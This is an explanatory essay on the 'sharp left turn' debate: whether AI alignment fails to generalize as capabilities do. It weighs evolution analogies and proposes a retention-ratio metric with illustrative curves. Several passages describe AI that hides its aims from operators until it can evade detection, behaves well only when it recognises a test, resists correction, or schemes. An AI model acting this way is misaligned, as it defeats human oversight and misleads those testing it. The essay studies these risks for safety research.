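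Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an individual's genes spread into later generations. It counts the individual's own offspring, plus the extra offspring that relatives have because of the individual's help, weighted by how many genes they share. A child carries half of its mother's genes, and a niece carries about a quarter of her aunt's. A woman who forgoes one child to save three nieces who would otherwise have died gives up 1/2 and gains 3/4, so her inclusive fitness rises. Nobody has to calculate this for selection to work. Gene variants that lead to higher fitness become more common because their carriers leave more copies.

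In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares uses human evolution to answer an objection about AI capabilities. Some people had told him that no single AI could take control of the future, because a larger organization, such as a state, would already have a slightly worse AI that could hold it back. He replies that humans "sharply kinked" the curves of the animal world. (A kink is a sudden change in a curve's slope, without a jump in its value.) With their machines, humans fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry much heavier cargo, and no rival species had a slightly worse aircraft.

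Soares also applies the evolution analogy to alignment. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They can't do either for the sake of genetic fitness because they can't reason about it. Humans can reason about fitness, but gaining that ability didn't change their motives. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation about descendants. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their appetites with the explicit pursuit of fitness.

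Yudkowsky made a related point years earlier in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds are suited to a world of apples, roast rabbit and near-starvation, but people now live in one with cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

### A bottleneck in passing on knowledge

Pope rejects both uses of the case. His objection to the first begins with the fact that, in most species, everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only genes carry over, and the mix of genes changes slightly with each generation. Humans also pass on part of what they have learned, through culture.

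To estimate how much difference this makes, Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of human knowledge, that still leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, so culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genes do.

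Pope assumes that one brain update is worth about as much as one generation of selection, which he considers conservative. He also assumes the figure of one part in 10,000 rather than measuring it. But these assumptions could be far off without changing his conclusion. On his figures, culture would keep pace with genes even if people passed on only one part in 1.2 billion.

Pope attributes the human sharp left turn to our ancestors finding a way to preserve learning that death had previously erased, rather than to brains suddenly becoming much better at learning. He thinks brains had been improving smoothly, through greater size and efficiency, but that this mattered little while what individuals learned was lost when they died. Once our ancestors could preserve it, an enormous amount of previously wasted learning became useful.

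Pope argues that AI developers have no waste comparable to evolution's to recover. They put most of their computing into a single large run, rather than training a network for a billion steps, deleting it, slightly adjusting its starting conditions and beginning again. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. He also cites a training method that used 10 to 40 times more computing on an inner learning loop than on the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

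Developers discard old models when they train new ones, but little is lost because each leading model takes far more computing power to train than the last. If each took ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have taken only about a ninth as much as the newest one. Even perfect reuse of that work would bring a modest gain, far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

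Pope illustrates his conclusion with a fictional carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane clowns from space who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers also have to worry about fires, but they can learn almost nothing from this case. Similarly, he argues, if we understand what caused the human turn, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop mentioning evolution when we forecast AI, even as an illustration.

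### Two other routes to fast progress

Pope still thinks that AI progress could become very fast in two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, creating a feedback loop in which progress speeds up abruptly around the time their contributions overtake those of humans. They could also gather new data very quickly, which Byrnes thinks depends on discernment.

He expects a smaller relative jump from either route than humans got from culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He gives no calculation for this, though he gives one for culture. He also expects these routes to be easier to manage, since early forms of both already exist and developers can experiment on them. He expects the gains to be less general, too. Humans became competent in many fields by building up knowledge about each of them, so he sees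 no reason for an AI's abilities to spread suddenly to new fields without corresponding training data.

Pope expects alignment techniques to keep working through such a period because they have kept working through human research so far. He considers eight techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance, even though the researchers behind the advances weren't trying to keep the techniques working. For example, letting a model look up stored text while it works might make developers' existing RLHF settings work less well, but he thinks ordinary engineering could fix that.

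These are Pope's untested expectations about each pair. People could supervise the systems that all eleven advances produced, so his argument is strongest for AI research that resembles human research but is faster. It is weaker for an advance that lets a system learn without supervision, which is the case that worries Soares.

### What the analogy may still show

In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that Pope's two routes closely resemble the mechanisms Pope credits for the human turn. He compares an AI that helps with AI research to people working out how to teach other people, and an AI that seeks out training data to people preparing lessons for their children. Pope replied that the first resemblance is slight and the second moderate. He also argued that resemblance is the wrong test, and that forecasters should work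 out what caused the human turn and check whether the same causes would have the same effect in AI.

Mowshowitz also argues that human history is some reason to believe in the sharp left turn, because a different history would have been some reason to doubt it. In that history, civilization would have developed steadily over millions of years, and humans would have consciously aimed mostly at their genetic fitness.

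Pope argues that the human turn is no evidence for or against a general tendency of learning processes toward sharp left turns. If the tendency exists, the human turn was almost certain to happen. But Pope thinks it was almost certain even if the tendency doesn't exist, because the bottleneck was enough to cause it. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the human turn if the tendency exists divided by its probability if it doesn't, is therefore about 1. He regards Mowshowitz's alternative history as practically impossible.

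Both arguments are valid, and which one matters more depends on how much we trust Pope's explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives it a 70% chance of being right. They think the human turn was certain to happen if Pope's explanation is right or if there is a general tendency, and had only a 10% chance otherwise. The probability of the turn without a general tendency is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.73, or about 1.4, which is very weak evidence for the tendency. If they gave Pope's explanation only a 10% chance, the ratio would be above 5.

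Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts the explanation. He notes that many animals already pass on something besides genes. Some teach their young, many learn by imitation, and beavers leave behind dams. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which suggests a substantial capacity for copying. He finds it suspicious that no earlier species took advantage of passing on knowledge if it was so valuable and the means were available.

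Pope's arithmetic makes this harder to explain, since even a tiny fraction of lasting knowledge should have outpaced genetic evolution. A defender of Pope can reply that a young beaver inherits a dam but not a better method of building dams, so knowledge doesn't accumulate. That seems right, but the explanation must then cover why human knowledge did accumulate, and passing more information between generations may not be enough. Byrnes thinks a species also needs to select good ideas and build on them.

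Kulveit suggests that culture may have started more like an epidemic. An idea spreads if each person who holds it passes it to more than one other person on average, and otherwise it dies out. Crossing that threshold could have begun a second kind of evolution, among ideas, which led to fire, symbolic language and specialized work. He also imagines that our ancestors had long been able to pass on plenty of information but gained a great advantage only when somebody found one particular short message, in which case the change could have been very abrupt. He doesn't claim that either story is true. He argues that we know too little about how culture began to rule out a discontinuity, and he shares Pope's skepticism about drawing strong conclusions from evolution.

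He also doubts that AI training is free of waste. In 2023, a user could explain something new to GPT-4, open a new chat, and find that the model had retained none of it. Pope describes a similar loss in animals, whose learning disappears when they die. We can't infer from human evolution how much AI systems would gain by keeping what they learn.

### A designer called Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor match for AI training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he compares the human genome to the code programmers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. For a closer analogy, he replaces natural selection with a fictional designer, a demigod called Ev.

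Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes about as successfully as possible. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food when they are hungry. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until they behave as she hoped, and then stops intervening.

If evolution were a designer who came back in 2025, much of what she saw would surprise her. Nobody bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, even though donating could give them many more children. Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others take drugs to change the appetite, attention or fertility that she gave them. The drive for novelty that she included so that people would explore their surroundings now keeps many of them indoors playing video games.

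Ev had never managed to make people want genetic fitness itself. This hardly mattered in her tests, because drives like hunger led to the right behavior anyway, but it mattered increasingly as people gained the power to change their surroundings. Byrnes thinks programmers who choose an AI's drives and test them in a limited environment could be similarly surprised.

The story avoids part of Pope's objection, because Ev designs humans once and no slow outer process keeps deleting what they learn. It still includes the rise of culture, which Pope might call a one-time event. Byrnes replies that the surprises have not stopped, and he is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she skipped another 100,000 years. He also imagines that she designed wasps and trees and checked on each after 5,000 generations. Sometimes an animal no longer behaved as she intended because the climate had changed,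 and occasionally one had altered its own habitat, for instance by digging holes. But no other creature had changed its own circumstances as fast or as wildly as humans did.

But Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI while it works. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a great deal of difference, so his analogy applies mainly to autonomous learning. The story also doesn't add a second example of divergence, because everything Ev finds on her return comes from human history.

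Ev could also be surprised without being disappointed. Suppose future humans replace their DNA with a similar molecule that prevents cancer. Ev might be delighted if she only wanted them to pass on genetic material of some kind, or horrified if she cared about DNA itself. Byrnes notes that either goal would have led her to the same original design.

### Have humans abandoned genetic fitness?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims that he thinks people confuse. The first is that humans do not literally optimize for genetic fitness, but regularly trade it off against other things. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He hopes the first is uncontroversial and sees more room for argument about the second.

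Kaj Sotala questions whether selection ever had fitness as its target. In a comment under Soares's post, he points out that biologists usually measure the fitness of a gene variant relative to others in the same species, so it is unclear what optimizing a whole species for fitness would mean. He later argued that selection favors particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favors them. For example, dark peppered moths became common when soot blackened English cities, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. The traits that selection favored in humans include the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, which most people still have.

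Sotala also disputes that contraception broke a link that had held until then. Foraging peoples limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, because small children were hard to carry and feed. Farmers had larger families because their children could work. He argues that people have always weighed having children against other things, and still do. He thinks training an AI to care about human values would be more like selecting humans to care about their offspring than like optimizing them for fitness. If so, human history would be weak evidence that alignment lasts.

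Jacob Cannell, who has written about AI and the brain, goes further. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he describes the worry as one about an optimizer that arises inside another optimization process and takes over for its own ends. He had already argued, in a comment under Soares's post, that this did not happen with humans. He wrote that humans are orders of magnitude more successful than other apes by any measure of genetic fitness, that many nobles deliberately planned to extend their bloodlines, and that some people today use technology to have as many children as kings once did. He sees the present variety of lifestyles as a period of experiment, after which the lineages that have more children will dominate, unless AI changes the world first.

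Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked in 2024 whether we had really forsaken natural selection. In Byrnes's summary of her case and Cannell's, humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants might one day settle the universe. Byrnes also notes that most countries are well below the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population steady.

Population size and birth rates support different conclusions. If women everywhere had 1.4 children on average, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the last, and after ten generations fewer than 2% as many people would be born. Cannell would expect selection for larger families to reverse the decline well before then. But that would happen because natural selection kept acting on people, not because most people had adopted its target. It would reassure an AI developer only if something similar would keep correcting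 an AI after it became very capable.

Population size also measures an outcome, so it doesn't show what people were aiming for. A species can multiply because its members like food, sex and company, even if hardly any of them care about genes. Similarly, an AI with its own goals might do people a lot of good for as long as those goals happened to coincide with theirs.

Sotala is right that human drives have mostly stayed the same, but Soares's argument doesn't require new ones. The same drives can have very different results once people have more options. The drive to breathe produces almost the same behavior in every setting, while curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave the choice of action almost entirely open. For nearly all of history, nobody knew how to eradicate a disease, but once people learned how, these drives led them to eradicate smallpox. The unforeseen behavior was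 good in this case but not in others, such as making fentanyl.

The disagreement is about what in human evolution corresponds to the developers' intention. Humans are still largely aligned if it is the drives that selection favored, but not if it is the genetic fitness those drives used to produce. AI developers face the same distinction between a proxy reward and the thing they want it to stand for. Sotala's comparison is reassuring if they can make an AI care about human values, much as selection made humans care about their children. If they can only reward behavior that usually accompanies such care, an AI could keep every habit it learned in training and still turn out as Soares fears.

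Pope thinks that both sides are comparing the wrong things. Each person learns their values from birth in the environment they grow up in, which today includes ice cream, so he regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. Their different behavior is unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how a single trained system would act in a new situation. In a comment under Soares's post, he proposes comparing a person's values with whatever activates the reward circuitry in that person's brain. His argument accounts for the change in people's behavior better than it addresses Ev's predicament, because the drives themselves took shape in one environment and now operate in another.

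### What one case can establish

The human case is enough to show that a process that selects for one result can produce a general intelligence that understands the result but mostly doesn't pursue it. This holds even if Pope is right about the bottleneck, and Byrnes still accepts evolution as an existence proof for claims about learning algorithms in general. But nobody was trying to align humans with their genes. Soares acknowledges that developers have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee the problem and adjust their training.

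AI development will resemble evolution in some ways and differ from it in others. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, observes in a comment under Soares's post that any solution to alignment will use at least one of the differences. The example of human evolution therefore does not help distinguish a plan that uses such a difference well from one that does not.

Human evolution is much weaker evidence of how often to expect a sharp left turn. *Biomimetic alignment* treats the match between animals' brains and their genes, which has lasted for some 540 million years, as a model for aligning AI. Kulveit similarly remarks that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours. Counted by species, sharp left turns are extremely rare. But Soares expects alignment to fail only once capabilities generalize very well, and other animals never met that condition. A squirrel, for example,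 has no concept of genetic fitness, so it can't decide against pursuing it.

That leaves one trial. Someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect alignment to fail half the time, and after one failure, two-thirds of the time. Even this modest change assumes that humans count as a failure, which Cannell denies, and that natural selection and AI training are the same kind of process, which Pope denies. The case is also subject to selection bias. Only a species whose capabilities had generalized far could ask the question, so we would find one such species in our own past however rarely they arise.

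How sharp the turn looks depends on the measure and the time scale. Soares sees a sharp turn in what the most capable species can do with its machines. Pope agrees that human progress accelerated sharply, but he thinks the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly. A change that looks sudden against millions of years of evolution can also take hundreds of human generations. For AI, Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years.

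There is no agreed curve for alignment to compare with these. By number of living descendants, human alignment improved enormously as farming and medicine allowed populations to grow, but it was always low if the measure is how far people consciously aim at fitness. In item 15 of his list, Yudkowsky places the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capabilities, and thinks that people departed from genetic fitness only later, during a rapid burst of new technology that included contraception. If he is right, anyone monitoring birth rates would have seen good results for more than 40,000 years after capabilities began to rise.

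## What shape of curve does the claim imply?

People who expect AI to repeat the human pattern have described the change as a bend, a leap or a transition lasting years. Each would give developers a different amount of warning. Comparing them requires a way to plot capability and alignment on the same graph.

### A common scale

Capability and alignment share no unit. A model might solve 80% of coding problems and refuse 95% of dangerous requests, but that doesn't make it more aligned than capable. It does make sense to ask how much of each survives in unfamiliar territory. Developers can keep some kinds of task or situation out of training and use them only for testing. These are held-out domains. A retention ratio is the score in held-out domains divided by the score in trained domains. Call this ratio *C* for capability and *A* for alignment. The gap is then

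*G* = *C* − *A*.

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems of the kinds it trained on and 60% of problems of held-out kinds. It keeps three-quarters of its skill, so *C* = 0.75. If it acts as its developers intended in 90% of trained situations and 45% of held-out ones, it keeps half of its good conduct, so *A* = 0.50. The difference, *G*, is 0.25. If Millidge is right that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, *G* will be negative.

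Soares offered no measure, and one based on held-out domains is only one possibility. One weakness is that language models train on so much text that it is hard to be sure a domain is held out. Held-out domains can also be close to the training data or far from it. For a model that learned to add two-digit numbers, both ten-digit addition and nuclear physics would qualify. People can also score only the domains they understand, which rules out many of the ones that worry Soares.

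The division causes trouble too. A model that scores 50% everywhere has a perfect ratio of 1 without being good at anything. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 50% in trained domains and guesses blindly in the others will get 25% there, and so appear to keep half its skill. (Subtracting the score for guessing fixes this.)

The alignment ratio, *A*, treats all failures alike, so a model that flatters users in a tenth of cases gets the same score as one that sabotages its off switch just as often. It also measures behavior rather than goals, so a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test will still get an excellent score.

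### Three shapes that end in the same place

With these limits in mind, imagine eleven generations of a model, numbered from *n* = 0 to *n* = 10. The numbers are invented.

In a widening gap, two curves separate steadily with no break in either. Let *C* = 0.50 + 0.04*n*, while *A* stays at 0.50.

In a kink, the slope changes suddenly but the value does not jump. For example, both ratios could equal 0.50 + 0.02*n* up to generation 5. After that, *C* would gain 0.08 per generation and *A* would stay at 0.60.

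In a discontinuity, the value itself jumps between one measured point and the next. Both ratios again equal 0.50 + 0.02*n* up to generation 5, but from generation 6 onward *C* is 1.00 and *A* stays at 0.60.

| Shape | *n* = 0 | *n* = 5 | *n* = 6 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap: *C*, *A* | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.50 |
| Widening gap: *G* | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
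| Kink: *C*, *A* | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.60 | 1.00, 0.60 |
| Kink: *G* | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Discontinuity: *C*, *A* | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60 | 1.00, 0.60 | 1.00, 0.60 |
| Discontinuity: *G* | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All three curves end with *G* = 0.40, but they look very different at generation 5. If the gap widens steadily, developers can already see half of it by then, and extending the trend in a straight line would predict the rest. If there is a kink or a discontinuity, developers have so far seen capability and alignment improve together, and extending that trend would wrongly predict that they always will.

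The kink gives some warning after generation 5. At generation 6 the gap is 0.08, which developers could easily mistake for noise if each ratio is uncertain by about 0.05. At generation 7 it is 0.16, which is much harder to dismiss, and developers still have three generations to respond. The discontinuity leaves them no generations to respond, because the full gap appears in the first model that has any gap.

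In these examples, alignment stops improving or never improves, but it doesn't get worse. Soares expects the gain in capability to break existing alignment, which would lower *A*. If *A* fell from 0.60 to 0.30 at generation 6 of the discontinuity, *G* would be 0.70. A gap can also open because *A* falls while *C* stays the same, so it helps to plot both ratios as well as the difference.

### Sudden exposure of an old weakness

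Soares's remark that alignment will be "revealed to be shallow" suggests a fourth shape, in which the weakness is there from the start but people discover it suddenly.

Suppose the developers' held-out tests contain only situations in which the system has little to gain by disobeying. Their measured *A* follows the reassuring line, rising from 0.50 to 0.60. Across all unfamiliar situations, including those where the system would gain by disobeying, the true ratio has been 0.20 in every generation. At generation 6 the system becomes able to get into the situations the tests left out, and the measured ratio drops abruptly to 0.20, although the true gap was already 0.30 at generation 0.

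More frequent testing would not have helped these developers, because each test would have repeated the same mistake. They needed different tests, or a way to examine the system's goals directly.

In 2021, responding to Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky suggested one reason why the weakness would come out all at once. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will not act against them, because it would risk getting caught. An AI that is very certain it can hide everything no longer has that reason to wait. An improvement of only a few percentage points in concealment can therefore completely change the AI's best strategy.

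A sudden exposure requires a system that already has a goal its operators would forbid and that plans around the risk of discovery. If its bad conduct came from unreliable habits instead, it would have no reason to hold back, and failures would appear at every stage. Sudden exposure therefore depends on much the same assumptions about coherent goals as Soares's claim that capability breaks alignment.

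### Which shape do the predictions describe?

Soares uses the phrase "sharply kinked" to describe human capabilities rather than AI capabilities, and he gives no curve for alignment. Elsewhere in the same post he says capabilities "leap forward", which sounds more like a discontinuity.

Soares had already objected to the word "discontinuity" in 2018, before he named the sharp left turn. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reports that, in his experience, people who apply the label to his views have usually misread them. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, each system to have its own learning curve, and some of those curves to be extremely steep at the start. Google's search engine, for instance, improved very fast between not working and working a little. AlphaZero's learning curve had no massive jumps, but the system wasn't just its predecessor AlphaGo with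 extra training. DeepMind had rebuilt the design, and the new version had a much steeper learning curve. Soares thought the important question was whether most progress would come from existing systems moving along their curves or from new systems starting on steeper ones.

Such a system could produce either a kink or a discontinuity, depending on when people measure it. Suppose the best existing AI scores 60 on some scale and gains 2 points a month, while a new design starts from 0 and gains 20. The new design overtakes the old one after three and a third months, at a score of about 67. If its makers test it continuously, the curve of the best measured score has a kink at that point, where its slope rises from 2 to 20. If they first test it after five months, when it scores 100 and the older AI scores 70, the curve jumps by 30 points.

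Katja Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. A jump during training would matter to her only if it led to such a gap between systems. Much of what Soares was describing would count as discontinuous by her definition, so the argument was partly about what the word means. Soares also expected real leaps from systems that rewrite themselves, but he didn't think this was the main disagreement.

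Optional claim 1b, which describes a discrete phase transition in capabilities, is the clearest match for the discontinuity. A widening gap between capabilities and alignment would be enough to meet the Alignment Forum's glossary definition, even without a sudden jump.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes bets on a transition of perhaps a couple of years, which falls between the two. Developers who tested their models every three months would get about eight measurements in two years, enough to see a steep slope instead of a jump. Byrnes doesn't take much comfort from this, because he expects people to squander the time.

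He described a sharper curve later in 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at figuring things out in essentially every field, but that a different, more brain-like kind of AI eventually will. He guesses that once this kind of AI can do anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will be enough to make it superintelligent. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario in which people and AIs put millions of person-years into making the same progress.

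Thirty person-years is two years of work for a team of 15, or about five weeks for a team of 300 if the work divides neatly. Byrnes's two descriptions may therefore be compatible, but the second allows for a much faster transition. Today's graphs are also less useful if he is right, because the curve will bend for a type of system that looked irrelevant until shortly before, and the curves for language models could stay smooth throughout. He expects alignment to become much harder at the same time, with the new systems far more prone to scheming and deception. These predictions depend on his belief that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. He says that he won't argue for this belief in that post and that he might be wrong about it.

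### What could make the transition rapid?

Bottlenecks are one possible cause of a sudden jump in capability. A project might need twenty skills, nineteen of them 99% reliable and one 10% reliable. If the project fails whenever any skill fails, and the skills fail independently, it succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising the weak skill to 90% raises the success rate to 74%, even though average reliability rises by only four percentage points. This is why Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights should have 95% of the final system's ability. He points out that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go.

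*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists pieces that AI may be missing, including long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. It says that nobody knows which piece matters or how close today's systems are to having it.

But a bottleneck isn't enough to make progress sudden. In the example, each 10 points of reliability in the weak skill adds about 8 points to the project's success rate. If developers improve that skill by 10 points per generation, success climbs steadily over eight generations. Success jumps only if the weak skill improves quickly, which might happen if someone finds a new method, or if the system already has the skill and needs only the right input to use it. Language models sometimes do tasks much better after seeing a few worked examples in their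 instructions, with no further training. This kind of change would be especially hard for alignment to handle, because methods that adjust the network's weights would have had no chance to act on the newly capable system.

Situational awareness, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as a bottleneck skill, could change both curves at once. Besides raising *C*, it can let a model recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which can change how the model behaves. Developers might then see both *C* and measured *A* rise while the system's behavior outside tests gets worse.

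Adding memory could produce a kink through feedback. Suppose each useful note a system writes to itself leads, on average, to *r* more useful notes. If *r* is 0.9, one note leads to a total of ten, counting itself, and the process dies out. If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 notes for each one at the start. The system's skill at taking notes may have improved smoothly between those two values. The book's supplement makes the same point with nuclear fission, where adding a little uranium raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above it. Because feedback can turn a smooth improvement into an abrupt change, it is a better argument for a kink than an ordinary bottleneck is.

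Withholding memory might not prevent this, because a system's outputs affect the world and some of them can come back later as inputs. A system that writes a web page and reads it a week later has a crude memory, even if its developers gave it none.

A system might also start to think faster after coming across an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field. Computing power that used to produce a day's worth of thinking would then produce a week's worth, and any safety scheme that relied on the system having only a day's worth would need revising.

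Most of these mechanisms can explain only why capability, *C*, would rise quickly. A well-aligned system could go through the same change and remain well aligned, so the case for a gap still depends on the arguments that alignment would not keep up.

### Effects of the axis and the metric

The shape also depends on what people plot. Suppose *C* rises by 0.04 every time developers use ten times as much computing power. They make one such increase a year for five years, and then new investment lets them make two a year. A graph of *C* against time has a kink in year five, where the slope doubles, but a graph against computing power on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. Byrnes predicts a new kind of AI that he guesses could reach human level with a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. Its results would appear far above the existing line on the graph against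 computing power.

The sharp left turn claim is about what happens to alignment as capability generalizes, rather than over time, so the most direct graph has *C* on the horizontal axis and *A* on the vertical. In the worked example, the widening gap becomes a flat line at 0.50. The kink becomes a line that climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 and then stays flat to the right-hand edge. The discontinuity has the same outline as the kink, but with no points between *C* = 0.60 and *C* = 1.00. On this graph, the kink and the discontinuity differ only in whether anyone can study a system partway through the change.

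Steady exponential growth can look like a sudden turn on an ordinary scale. If the longest task an AI can do starts at one hour and doubles at regular intervals, it reaches 1,024 hours after ten doublings. After five doublings it is only 32 hours, about 3% of the final value, so the curve looks flat and then shoots upward. On a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the same growth is a straight line.

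An ordinary scale can also hide a change that matters. Suppose the share of a system's actions that break its rules rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The share that follow the rules falls from 99.99% to 99%, which is barely visible on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%. But if the system takes a million actions a day, its violations rise from 100 a day to 10,000.

Pass/fail scoring is the best-known way to make smooth progress look abrupt. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model of scale *s* has an underlying score *Z*ₛ that varies continuously, and a benchmark reports only the probability that the score exceeds a threshold *τ*:

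*A*ₛ = P(*Z*ₛ > *τ*).

*A*ₛ here is a benchmark result and has nothing to do with alignment. If *Z*ₛ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average moves steadily from two points below the threshold to two points above, the pass rate rises from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% at each one-point step. A smaller standard deviation makes the climb steeper.

Requiring every part of an answer to be right has a similar effect. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives the formula: if a model gets each part right with probability *s* and errors are independent, it gets all *k* parts right with probability *s*ᵏ. For a task with 20 parts, raising *s* from 0.80 to 0.90 takes the score from 1% to 12%, and raising it to 0.99 takes the score to 82%.

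*G* can be large even when a model's skill and conduct are equally robust, if the two are scored differently. Suppose that in both, a model gets 99% of steps right in trained domains and 95% in held-out ones. If developers score capability by the share of correct steps, *C* = 0.95/0.99 = 0.96. If they score alignment by whether the model gets through a 20-step task without a single violation, *A* = 0.36/0.82 = 0.44. The gap is then 0.52, and all of it comes from the scoring. A fair comparison would require scoring both in the same way. The strict score may still be the right one for judging danger, since a single violation can sometimes do serious damage.

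Researchers disagree about how far this explains "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that these abilities may be an artifact of how models are scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who still found a tipping point when they used continuous metrics.

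Luck can also produce a jump in measured performance. Developers usually train only one model of each size, but training starts from random numbers, so a second attempt might turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks on addition from hundreds of random starts. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so the test measured modest generalization. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that mostly had not. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size, but a graph with one network per size could jump if the networks at two adjacent sizes came from different groups. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

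For the sharp left turn, this result means that a sudden rise in *C* from one model to the next might reflect chance, and the average model of that size might have improved only a little. But a developer who trains one very large model gets that particular model, not the average. Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold below the sizes at which most networks succeeded. Networks with a single layer never learned to generalize to longer numbers, however wide they were, and success became possible abruptly at three layers. The single-layer networks were still perfect on the lengths they had trained on, so tests on trained domains alone would not have revealed the threshold.

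### How a smooth gap can do sudden harm

Even a smooth gap can lead to a sudden disaster, because harm depends on what a system can do to the people around it. In the widening gap example, if people can contain a misaligned system only while *C* is below 0.80, containment works at generation 7 (*C* = 0.78, *G* = 0.28) but fails at generation 8 (*C* = 0.82, *G* = 0.32). Neither curve changes abruptly between those generations.

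*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* illustrates this with chess, using figures from Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic. Chess programs improved by about 50 points a year on the standard Elo rating scale for four decades. Yet a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. These figures don't quite fit together, because by the usual Elo formula a swing from 90% to 10% takes about 760 points, or 15 years at that pace. But 15 years is still short compared with 40, so the example still supports the point.

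In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky extends this to technology as a whole. He thinks one can always find a smooth curve somewhere in the history of an invention, but that its effects can still be abrupt. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it was critical, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the Flyer. He expects world economic output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, so watching it would give no warning.

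Christiano had argued in *Takeoff Speeds* that a slightly worse AI should come before an incredibly powerful one, and should have almost as large an effect. He gave a definition of slow takeoff that people could check, which is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so the economy would change unmistakably before the most extreme phase. Chimpanzees are nearly as well equipped as humans but have had a tiny fraction of our impact. Christiano answered this comparison by arguing that AI developers, unlike natural selection, are optimizing for usefulness, and that people tend to make steady progress on whatever they optimize for. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was treating as the default a relationship between technology and impact that differs from the one case we know.

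The chess example supports Christiano more than it might seem. At 50 rating points a year, a computer matches a player rated 1,000 points below a grandmaster 20 years before it matches the grandmaster, so amateurs had ample notice that computers would reach grandmaster level. If harm from AI works the same way, systems will defeat weak defenses long before strong ones, and a series of smaller incidents will precede the largest. The post on gradual progress concedes that dangerous abilities may arrive separately and give people time to study them, but adds that the earlier abilities will have had longer to mature by the time the last one arrives.

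A chess program, however, plays to win against amateurs as well as champions. An AI system that can foresee being corrected may prefer to lose early conflicts with people or avoid them, which is Yudkowsky's argument about concealment again. Whether a smooth gap would come with smaller warnings depends largely on this, because a patient system might not reveal the problem early, as a careless one would.

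### The least that every version requires

Every version of the sharp left turn that concerns alignment requires that, once an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond training, its alignment will by default generalize much less well. This means *G* must be large when *C* is high in distant domains. *G* may have been zero before then and may have grown at any speed, so the claim doesn't require a kink or a discontinuity. If alignment's weakness becomes apparent only late, *G* must be large in the situations the system eventually reaches, even if every earlier test measured it as zero.

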